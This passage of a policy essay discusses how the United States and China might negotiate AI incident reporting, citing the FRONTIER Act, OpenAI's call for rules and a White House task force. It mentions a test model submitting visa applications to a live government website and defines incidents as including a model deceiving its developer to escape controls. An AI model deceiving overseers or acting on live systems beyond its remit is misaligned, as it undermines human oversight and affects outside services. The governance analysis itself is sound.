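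An envoy who blamed the industry for the constraint would have an even weaker case. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

China would not have to draft a trial text from nothing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

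- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* says the deadline would be 72 hours and that loss of control would have to be reported even if it harmed nobody. China could ask whether the president would sign an agreement with this definition if Congress passed the bill. If the bill hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

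The administration is also developing its own reporting process. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way to report them. An envoy who said that only Congress could obtain such reports would have to explain this demand. China would still want to know what happens to a developer that refuses, because the demand would do little to bind developers without a penalty.

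The prediction about sharing reports with Beijing is more believable. When the House Science Committee approved a pilot programme for documenting AI models, it added a ban on participation by "foreign countries of concern", a label that American laws usually apply to China. That vote was not about incident reports, but it shows that members who support more disclosure at home may still refuse to include China. China could respond by proposing that the governments share only a short notice, without technical details, of any incident that could cross borders.

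If a Chinese envoy claimed that the security ministries would never allow incident reporting, the United States could not test the claim by counting legislators' votes. It could point out that China's internet regulator already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, under rules that took effect in November 2025. It could also propose a practice exchange, in which each government sends a report of an invented AI incident through the proposed reporting channel by an agreed date. If China's report arrived on time, that would show that the ministries can cooperate on a harmless case, though they might still withhold a report of a real incident.
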